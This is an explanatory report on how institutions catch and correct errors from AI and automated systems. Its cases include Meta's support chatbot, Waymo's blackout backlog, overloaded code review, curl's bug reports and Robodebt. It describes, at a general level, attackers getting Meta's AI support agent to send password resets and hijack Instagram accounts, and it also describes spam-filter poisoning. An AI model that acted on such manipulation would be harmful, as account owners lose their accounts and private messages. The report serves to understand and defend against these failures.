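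Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled the unused reset links. It then locked every account that might be affected until the user passed a security check, and told owners to reset their passwords through verified channels. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued for a day after Meta said it had fixed the problem. Some victims told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human.

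Getting back into an account does not undo all the harm, since hackers could already have read private messages. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) explains that when hackers changed a username, anyone could register the old one. Meta could not simply return it if another account had taken it. Valuable usernames sell for a lot of money, so attackers can justify putting far more effort into stealing one than a spammer can into delivering an advertisement.

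Meta said the breach "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". That is plausible, since checking an email address is a job for ordinary software. But Meta had connected that software to a tool that could start a password reset for anyone who asked, so one missing check exposed thousands of accounts.

According to the internal documents, Meta paused one experiment and left its other AI support products running. Europa Press contrasts this with the software company Salesloft, which took its chat tool Drift completely offline after an August 2025 breach involving the tool affected more than 700 organisations.

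### Deceiving a person instead

Account theft was a serious problem before the chatbot. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) reports that a group of state attorneys general wrote to Meta in 2024 about a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about takeovers. One old method is to contact a company's support staff, pose as the owner and persuade an employee to hand over the account.

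Suppose each call takes 15 minutes and one in 20 succeeds. A fraudster who calls for eight hours a day would steal about 70 accounts in 44 days, so stealing 20,225 in that time would take nearly 290 such fraudsters. After a failed call, a suspicious employee can also warn colleagues, and a story that fools one employee may not work on others. But an automated tool, as Android Authority points out, can repeat the same mistake around the clock for anyone who discovers how to cause it.

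Meta's support staff might also have sent reset links to the wrong addresses if their software had the same bug, though more slowly. Meta could close that route for every attacker in a day, whereas a company has to train each employee to recognise a new trick, and some will forget.

### False reports and false appeals

People can also attack the correction process. Days after Maine received Meta's breach notice, someone used the state's reporting system to submit fake notices in the names of the chat service Discord and the social platform VRChat. On 11 June, ClaimDepot's *VRChat Data Breach Compromises Over 2.4 Million User Accounts* (2026) repeated the VRChat notice as fact, including its convincingly exact figure of 2,436,782 people. The next day Maine temporarily disabled the public portal, according to Rescana's *Maine Data Breach Notification Portal Disabled After Fake Discord and VRChat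 Reports* (2026). The state also removed the fakes and began reviewing its procedures. While the portal was down, journalists and researchers could not look up genuine breaches there.

On a social network, a group can report a rival's harmless post many times to try to get the platform to remove it. A platform that acts on the number of reports is easy to manipulate this way. It can instead give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate, but first-time reporters will then have less influence, even when the violation is serious.

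Attackers can also exploit the way a system learns from its mistakes. Virus Bulletin discusses "poisoning", in which spammers try to corrupt what a filter learns by putting misleading words in their messages. In one experiment, the poisoned filter became more likely to treat legitimate mail as spam. One proposed defence was to ignore common words, because attackers can easily guess them.

False appeals can overwhelm a correction process even if all of them are rejected. The appeals team from earlier can settle 250 appeals a week and normally receives 200. If someone also sends it 300 false appeals a week, the backlog grows by 250 a week. If the team handles appeals in random order, half of the genuine appellants in the first week will have to wait. The attacker may need only a minute to submit each false appeal, or five hours a week, while staff would spend 50 hours rejecting them if each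 took ten minutes.

A quick initial check can reduce appeals to a number the team can handle, but it also rejects some genuine ones. Suppose it rejects 90 per cent of the false appeals and 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The team then receives 30 false appeals and 190 genuine ones a week, but ten people a week lose their appeal without a proper hearing. Suspending people who repeatedly send baseless complaints, as the Digital Services Act requires, is fairer to everyone else, but an attacker with many accounts can get around it.

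### When repetition is affordable

Email services can tolerate many provoked errors because each one does little harm. If a new trick gets 10,000 advertisements into inboxes and each takes three seconds to delete, the recipients lose about eight hours in total. Their reports help the service block the trick for everyone, and the spammer has to pay for another attempt. A trick that delivers 10,000 convincing requests for passwords is much harder to tolerate, even if the service blocks it just as quickly.

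An institution's experience with adversaries helps less when a single successful attack does serious or permanent damage. By the time anyone notices a pattern, the first victims may have lost their savings or had their private messages published. In these cases, the institution needs a safeguard that works before the action takes effect, and the same deception should not be able to defeat it.

For account recovery, a company could wait 48 hours before letting a new email address take control, and send a warning to the old one. If four out of five owners saw the warning in time to cancel the change, an attack on 20,225 accounts would succeed against about 4,000. Owners who were locked out would have to wait two days to get back in.

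## Scaled failures, when errors outgrow the checks

A scaled failure occurs when errors come in greater numbers or faster than the correction process was built to handle. This can happen even when nobody is attacking the process. For example, a company that uses AI to do twice as much work can rarely get its reviewers to work twice as fast.

### Waiting times near capacity

Delays start to grow well before an office receives more cases than it can settle, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order. They arrive at random, λ (lambda) a day on average, and the reviewer can handle an average of μ (mu) a day. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

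W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula comes from counting the cases ahead of a new arrival. When the reviewer finishes a case, the cases left in the queue are those that arrived while it was waiting or under review, on average λW of them. In a steady queue, a new case has the same average number ahead of it. The reviewer takes 1/μ of a day on average for each of those cases and for the new one, so W = (λW + 1) / μ, which rearranges to W = 1 / (μ − λ).

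For a reviewer who can handle 100 cases a day:

| Cases arriving each day | Average time to completion | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 100 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

In an eight-hour working day, 0.05 days is 24 minutes and 0.2 days is 96 minutes. So when arrivals rise by 19 per cent, from 80 to 95 cases a day, the average time quadruples. Cutting staff has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the gap between μ and λ. If arrivals stay at 80 and capacity falls from 100 to 85, the average is again 0.2 days. The reviewer's idle time, a fifth of the day, keeps the wait short, though a manager may see it as a chance to save money.

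The model assumes that cases arrive independently, so if errors bunch together on bad days, waits will be longer than it predicts. It also assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace however many cases are waiting. Real reviewers can hurry, which keeps the queue short, and a manager who watches only waiting times won't notice that they are catching fewer errors.

### Code review after a company doubled its output

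Programmers usually propose each change to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change is added. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

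The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the rest also came from AI. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Because the workforce had also grown, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

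Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company were reviewing more code than ever and commenting on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human had reviewed had risen to nine times its earlier level.

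The share of changes that the company had to reverse fell slightly, and developers who took up AI did not have a larger share of reversals afterwards. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. These results count against the idea that human review had been holding back a lot of bad code and that quality collapsed once reviewers were overloaded. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI may have written code that needed less correction. Many of the old human reviews may also have caught very little, since half of all changes had always gone through without a comment.

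The evidence is weaker on slower kinds of damage. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the number of reversals depends on how hard people are looking. He et al. warn that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later. They also found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without records of what each fix was for, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

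Human reviewers are paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. They still reviewed around 80 per cent of code changes with no trace of AI, but the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Compared with all changes in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent as many on other changes. Some of those other changes probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, but the fall in both groups still suggests that reviewers who have to read more AI-written code have less time for code written by people.

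### The curl project ends its bug bounty

The software company could add automated reviewers and approve some changes without a person. The volunteers and engineers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that a huge number of devices rely on, had fewer options. Their project used to offer a bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. This correction process works only if the maintainers can tell real reports from worthless ones quickly enough.

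AI let people write long, plausible reports of nonexistent flaws with almost no effort, while a maintainer might need hours to establish that a flaw wasn't real. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

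It also moved its reporting to another site, which Stenberg (2026) called a mistake in *curl security moves again*. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, its previous service, still without paying rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were better and more numerous from then on. In a weekly note on 11 April, Stenberg put the rate of reports at a little over double that of 2025. Ending the rewards probably deterred people who were only after money, but AI models were also improving quickly, so the end of the bounty can't explain all of the improvement in the reports.

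The improvement did not make the maintainers' work easier. By the autumn, made-up reports had practically disappeared and the project had received hundreds of mostly accurate ones within a few months, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* and Stenberg's other posts from those weeks. A maintainer can close a false report and forget it, but has to fix a real fault, test the repair and often write a public notice. Stenberg called the new challenge "much harder" and said all the key maintainers were strained and overloaded.

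On 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers judged that 5 were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one described the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. The email's precision was 11 per cent for vulnerabilities and 91 per cent for things to fix, so a perfect filter for reports with nothing to fix would have spared the maintainers only four. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, eleven of the reported bugs still needed attention.

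Ignoring the reports would be dangerous. The same Anthropic service had found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The project has instead raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so that fewer reports need the full procedure. Since 26 October it has also asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the repair.

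### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, the cases waiting for an answer were cars stopped in the road, so they couldn't wait until next week the way a bug report to software maintainers can.

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Robotaxi companies around the world use such staff to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken light. But one Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of cars met dark lights that evening.

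*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. In a later filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) put the start of the surge at about 5 p.m., some five hours after the first lights failed. It suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, Waymo's staff or someone else had to fetch it. According to the company, the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers.

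If a fleet grows and its remote staff doesn't, delays can grow faster than the fleet. Suppose a company has 800 cars and remote staff who can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, which the staff can easily handle. In a blackout each moving car sends one every 15 minutes, which would come to 53 a minute if all 800 were moving. But waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about 200 cars are stopped and the other 600 are sending 40 requests a minute. Each wait lasts about five minutes. If the company doubles its fleet without hiring more remote staff, the staff can still keep only 600 cars moving in a blackout. The other 1,000 are stopped for about 25 minutes at a time.

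The confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages. Waymo said it had set them up "during our early deployment" and was adjusting them to match its current scale. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car held up a public transport vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. The power cut that caused Waymo's errors had also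 given dispatchers about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual, which used up much of the city's capacity to correct those errors.

The two accounts do not fully agree. Firefighters found a Waymo blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2.20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four incidents. SFMTA also concedes that its records undercount the incidents and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. But there had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got an effective response only after the mayor texted Waymo.

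Most of Waymo's fixes reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests alerts staff so that they can step in earlier. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily estimate how large an outage the company could now handle.

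State regulators have so far left much of the question open. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that commission staff asked Waymo in May for its procedures in major disruptions, then approved the company's expansion into more of the state in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The staff replied that their task was only to check Waymo's passenger safety plan against existing rules, and that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for road safety. They therefore did not judge how Waymo handled the blackout when they approved the expansion. By then, San Francisco's mayor was calling for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi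 rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Robodebt

In San Francisco, the backlog formed in public and lasted for hours. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, ran for years before the government stopped it, partly because the department that made the errors had arranged for other people to correct them.

Australia bases unemployment and similar benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office records what they earn in a year. Officials had long compared the two sets of records to find people who might have under-reported their income, then investigated each case, for example by asking employers for payslips. From 2015 the government automated this process. Where the system had no fortnightly figures, it divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

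Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people whose income is steady. Suppose someone has no job for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports earning nothing, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system would calculate that they had been overpaid by $450 in each fortnight without work, and would demand $5,850 that they did not owe. People who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits, so the method failed for the people it was most often applied to.

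Automation also increased the number of cases. Officials had reviewed about 20,000 a year, and at its height the new system started about 20,000 a week. The department could do this because it no longer investigated each case. It sent people a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy, often with payslips from years earlier and from employers that might no longer exist. If they could not find the papers or did not reply, in some cases because the letter never reached them, the department treated the average as proof of the debt. Debt collectors pursued many of these people, and the government took money from some people's tax refunds.

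In effect, the department had shifted the work of correcting errors to the people affected. If each of 433,000 people spent five hours looking for records and waiting on the phone, they did about 2.2 million hours of unpaid work, as much as 1,200 full-time staff do in a year. None of it would have appeared in the department's accounts, where the scheme looked like a saving. People who were ill or had moved often were the least able to do this work, and many paid debts they did not owe.

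Some appeals succeeded. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. These rulings corrected individual errors, and the department did not challenge them, but it kept averaging. The decisions were unpublished, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging had no valid legal basis. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and agreed to pay $112 million in compensation, then another $475 million in 2025. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither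 fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt's computers did what officials had designed them to do, so better software would not have saved it. A human clerk who averaged incomes would have made the same error, but far fewer times in a year, and might have asked why so many people were objecting.

### When AI shrinks the correction process

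In each of these cases the volume of work grew. Capacity can also fall while the volume stays the same, and AI can cause that in several ways.

An employer can cut the staff who do the checking, as Meta did with some of its moderation teams. The queue formula shows why this can look safe for a while. If an office receives 50 cases a day, cutting its capacity from 100 reviews a day to 90 raises the average time per case only from 0.02 to 0.025 days. If it receives 88, the same cut raises the average sixfold, from about 0.08 to 0.5 days.

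People can also lose skill when a machine does the part of the work that kept them in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight suspicious growths, but still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, the figure for patients examined without the AI was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. If the whole difference was lost skill, about 39 of those 648 patients had undetected adenomas that the doctors would have found before the AI arrived.

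The study cannot establish that, because it compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of doctors, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over so many. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been overworked. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. A change in the workload or the patients would explain that more easily than a loss of unaided skill would.

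The possibility still matters to any institution that counts on people as a backup. In Aberdeen, human readers covered for the breast-screening AI when images failed to reach it, but they would be a weaker backup if they had become used to the machine's marks.

Attention can fade faster than skill. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. A reviewer who checks a very accurate AI is in much the same position, because almost all of its output is correct.

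This doesn't cancel the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, its staff get one in ten wrong, and a reviewer misses 16 per cent of those errors. Then 160 errors get through. If an AI gets only one in 100 wrong and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of those errors, 30 get through. But if a faulty update raises the AI's error rate to one in ten, a reviewer who expects almost no errors will let 300 through, nearly twice as many as when staff made the decisions. The volunteers in the experiment were not professional reviewers, so the size of the effect in an office could be quite different.

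*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that safety reviews should ask directly whether an AI system makes an institution better or worse at correcting errors before counting higher output as an improvement. Reviewers would check, for example, whether people can still trace a decision to its evidence and contest it, and whether experts can overrule the system in practice. The paper warns about "fictional human oversight", in which someone signs off on decisions without the time, information or authority to judge them. A high approval rate can't reveal this, because people approve nearly everything both when the AI is excellent and when they have stopped looking. To tell the two apart, the paper recommends measuring how long people spend on each case and how many deliberately planted errors they find.

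The paper is an argument and offers no new data, so it can't show how often AI weakens correction. AI can also strengthen it, as curl's maintainers learned when a scanner found a serious flaw that people had missed. An institution might reasonably accept a weaker check in return for far fewer errors, but it would need to know it was making that trade. He and colleagues had to work out the fall in human review from the software company's records, because the company's official measure of success counted only finished changes.

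Restoring an old model is also easier than rebuilding a team of reviewers. Microsoft ended one of its spam-filter failures by restoring the previous version of a model. An office that has let its reviewers go, or stopped training new ones, would need months or years to replace them, and errors would continue in the meantime.

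## Matching a deployment to the capacity for handling its errors

A team of reviewers takes a long time to rebuild, so an institution should find out how much correction an AI system will need before changing anyone's job. It can do this in six steps: describe the existing correction process, measure the old errors and the spare capacity, run the AI without letting it act, compare the errors case by case, release the AI in stages, and expand only while correction keeps up with the errors.

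The example throughout is an invented benefits office. Its staff decide 2,000 claims a day and get 3 per cent of them, or 60, wrong. A separate team can correct 80 errors a day. The office is considering an AI system that gets 2 per cent wrong.

### Before the AI decides anything

Managers can usually describe the official process for correcting an error, from complaint to reversal to back payment. They are less likely to know that a front-desk clerk catches some errors by noticing an odd letter and taking it to a colleague. If the office closes the front desk when it deploys the AI, it loses that check without anyone deciding to remove it.

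The correction team sees only the errors that claimants dispute. If claimants dispute two in three, the team sees 40 a day, which would make the staff look as accurate as the AI. To find the real error rate, specialists have to decide a random sample of claims again. A sample of 500 would contain about 15 errors, which is consistent with a rate of 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, too wide a range to show whether the staff's error rate differs from the AI's. A sample of 2,000 would narrow the range to between 2.3 and 3.8 per cent.

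Next, the AI decides the same claims as the staff, but the office only records the AI's decisions and sends out the staff's. Say that over ten days they each decide 20,000 claims, the staff get 600 wrong and the AI gets 400 wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. If each decision is a simple yes or no, the two disagree on 800 claims, and specialists can settle all of those. The 100 shared errors are among the 19,200 claims on which the two agree, so an office that looked only at disagreements would put the AI's error rate at 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Checking 1,000 of the agreed claims at random should turn up about five shared errors, enough to show that such errors exist.

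The office can then compare the two sets of errors on the six points described earlier, such as how severe they are and who is affected. It still won't know how claimants will respond to the AI's decisions, because nobody has received one yet.

### The same AI in three situations

Assume that every error comes to light on the day it happens and that the team always corrects 80 a day if there are that many. The backlog at the end of each period would be:

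| Who decides, and how many claims a day | Errors a day | After 2 days | After 10 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, 6,000 | 120 | 80 | 400 | 800 |
| AI, 2,000, faulty update on the first two days | 200, then 40 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

At the present volume, the AI is an improvement in every respect. At three times the volume, it is still more accurate than the staff, but after 20 working days a person who receives a wrong decision waits ten more working days for a correction, and the wait keeps growing. The faulty update raises the error rate to 10 per cent for two days, and the team needs six more days to clear the remaining 240 errors.

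In practice, complaints would arrive over several weeks, which lowers the peak but delays the warning. Queues also start to form before errors reach 80 a day, as the queue formula showed.

The team could in theory keep up with 4,000 claims a day, since 2 per cent of 4,000 is 80. But it would then have no time to recover from anything:

| Claims a day | Normal errors a day | Backlog after two days at 10% | Working days to clear it |
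|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 240 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 440 | 22 |
| 3,500 | 70 | 540 | 54 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 640 | Never |

An office that wants to recover from such an update within about a month should cap the AI at 3,000 claims a day. It can raise the cap when it hires more people to correct errors, or when the AI's measured error rate falls.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has been releasing an AI system in stages since January 2026. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, handles requests to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.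 After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The first phase can prevent harm, but it saves physicians little time. In the second, a patient may already have taken the wrong medicine by the time the physician disagrees. The agreement therefore allows the AI to renew only medicines on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances, and limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician. Pharmacists also know which renewals come from the AI and can send any of them to a physician. The state can end the agreement at any time.

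Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines, sets two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of the first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. If physicians would disagree with a system 3 per cent of the time in the long run, it has about a one in eight chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second.

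TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious.

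A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. If only disputed renewals got a second review, that review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer comparison would measure how often two physicians disagree when they review the same random cases. Utah now expects companies to publish that baseline next to the AI's disagreement rate, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's standard, though the two pilots cover different medicines and may count agreement differently.

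About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A practitioner still had to authorise every request, so this is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together but is little evidence about the AI alone. Doctronic's own physicians also reviewed the requests, though the state has since begun an independent review. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare said the next phase would check 10 per cent of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the signed agreement.

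### Error budgets

Software companies have a rule that changes to a service stop once it has used up its error budget, an agreed amount of failure in a given period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game that should handle 99.9 per cent of requests successfully. Its budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 errors in a million requests over four weeks. If the game exceeds that, its engineers halt all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back on target.

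The rule targets changes because they cause most outages, roughly 70 per cent by Thurgood's account. Google Cloud (2018) treats a freeze as a last resort. In another example from Google Cloud, automatic alerts come first, then the engineers who run the service ask its developers for help, and they block releases only after that.

The benefits office can use the same idea, but it should set its budget as a number of errors rather than a percentage, because each wrong benefit decision takes up staff time, while a player whose request fails can often try again. If the office set its budget at the old error rate of 3 per cent, then at 6,000 claims a day it would allow 3,600 errors in 20 working days. The AI would make 2,400, so the office would keep using it while 800 people waited. A budget of 1,200 errors, the number the staff used to make in 20 days, would run out after ten days.

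Even that budget would not stop the faulty update at 2,000 claims a day, because the AI's 1,120 errors over two bad days and 18 normal ones stay within it. Thurgood's policy also requires an investigation whenever a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget. The update meets that threshold, since it caused 320 more errors than usual, or 27 per cent of the budget. But an investigation starts after the damage, so the office also needs a way to stop the AI on the first bad day.

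### Audits, stops and limits

Random audits find errors that no claimant disputes, and can also trigger an automatic stop. If specialists recheck 100 random decisions a day, they should find about two errors normally and ten after the faulty update. Software could suspend the AI whenever the specialists find six or more in a day. That rule would catch the update on its first day about 94 per cent of the time, with a false alarm roughly once every three months. The backlog would peak at 120 instead of 240. But at 15 minutes a claim, the audits would take 25 hours of staff time a day, the work of three full-time staff.

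Trying an update on a few cases first is a cheaper way to handle correlated failures. If the new version decides one claim in ten, it makes 20 errors a day and the old version makes 36 on the rest. The institution can handle these 56 errors a day without a backlog.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two failures of the company's network, which carries traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare sent an automatic update for its bot-detection AI to data centres in hundreds of cities at once, and the network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, another instant change interrupted 28 per cent of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and automatically reversed bad releases, but it had not done the same for changes to settings and data files.

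Cloudflare says that by May 2026 it had extended staged release to most of those changes. If the bot detector now receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through. The company expects that the November update would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before monitoring caught it. Staging doesn't have to be slow, since one of Cloudflare's systems started the process more than 50 times in a week. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that the extra work and delay make little sense for many smaller companies. Delay is also a problem when an update protects against attacks, and Cloudflare had been sending out changes instantly partly to stay ahead of attackers.

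The benefits office needs a fallback for when the AI stops. It could restore the previous version, keep paying existing claimants the last amount a person approved, and send new claims to staff. That works only if the office still employs enough staff to decide them.

A fallback should also be able to detect trouble without relying on the same information as the AI. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train with pressure sensors in its doors that protect a passenger the camera system misses. The office could write a simple program that suspends the AI if the number of refusals suddenly rises by half. The program would count refusals without reading the claims, so it couldn't misread them, but it would not detect a fault that caused as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals.

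Fraud needs another safeguard. If someone submits 20 false claims in a day, an audit of 100 out of 2,000 will include one of them on average, far too few to trigger the stop. So the office might hold any second claim that uses the same bank account until a person has checked it. Utah similarly requires Doctronic to verify identities, so that a patient can't get extra medicine by opening several accounts. Outside testers still found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The state replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but that is little evidence that they prevent deliberate abuse.

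### Failures too rare for a trial

Suppose the AI has a fault that cancels a claimant's entire payment once in 50,000 decisions. The ten-day trial has only a one in three chance of including such an error. At 2,000 claims a day, the fault would affect about ten people a year after the trial. A longer trial would help, but testing for every rare fault this way would take years.

Limiting what the AI may do on its own protects against rare faults that nobody has found. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends letting AI take low-risk actions automatically, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. At the benefits office, a person could confirm any decision to cancel a payment, however accurate the AI had been. The paper also warns that people come to rely on a system faster than its record justifies, because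 serious failures are too rare to correct their impression of its reliability.

Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, an article on military uses of AI, argues that when a system is very reliable, engineers stop preparing for failures they never see. Google has deliberately caused faults in its own internal services for this reason. Cloudflare held an emergency drill for more than 200 staff in April 2026. A benefits office could have its staff decide claims without the AI one day a month, which would keep them in practice and show whether the fallback works.

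### When someone else pays for the errors

An operator that doesn't bear the cost of its errors has less reason to pay for any of this. Suppose correcting a wrong refusal costs the benefits office $30, while the claimant loses $400 in late fees and borrowing. A cheaper AI would save the office $2 a claim but get 5 per cent wrong instead of 3. For every 100 claims, the office would save $200 and spend $60 on the two extra errors, a net gain of $140, while claimants would lose another $800. If the office had to compensate them, it would lose $660 by switching to the cheaper system.

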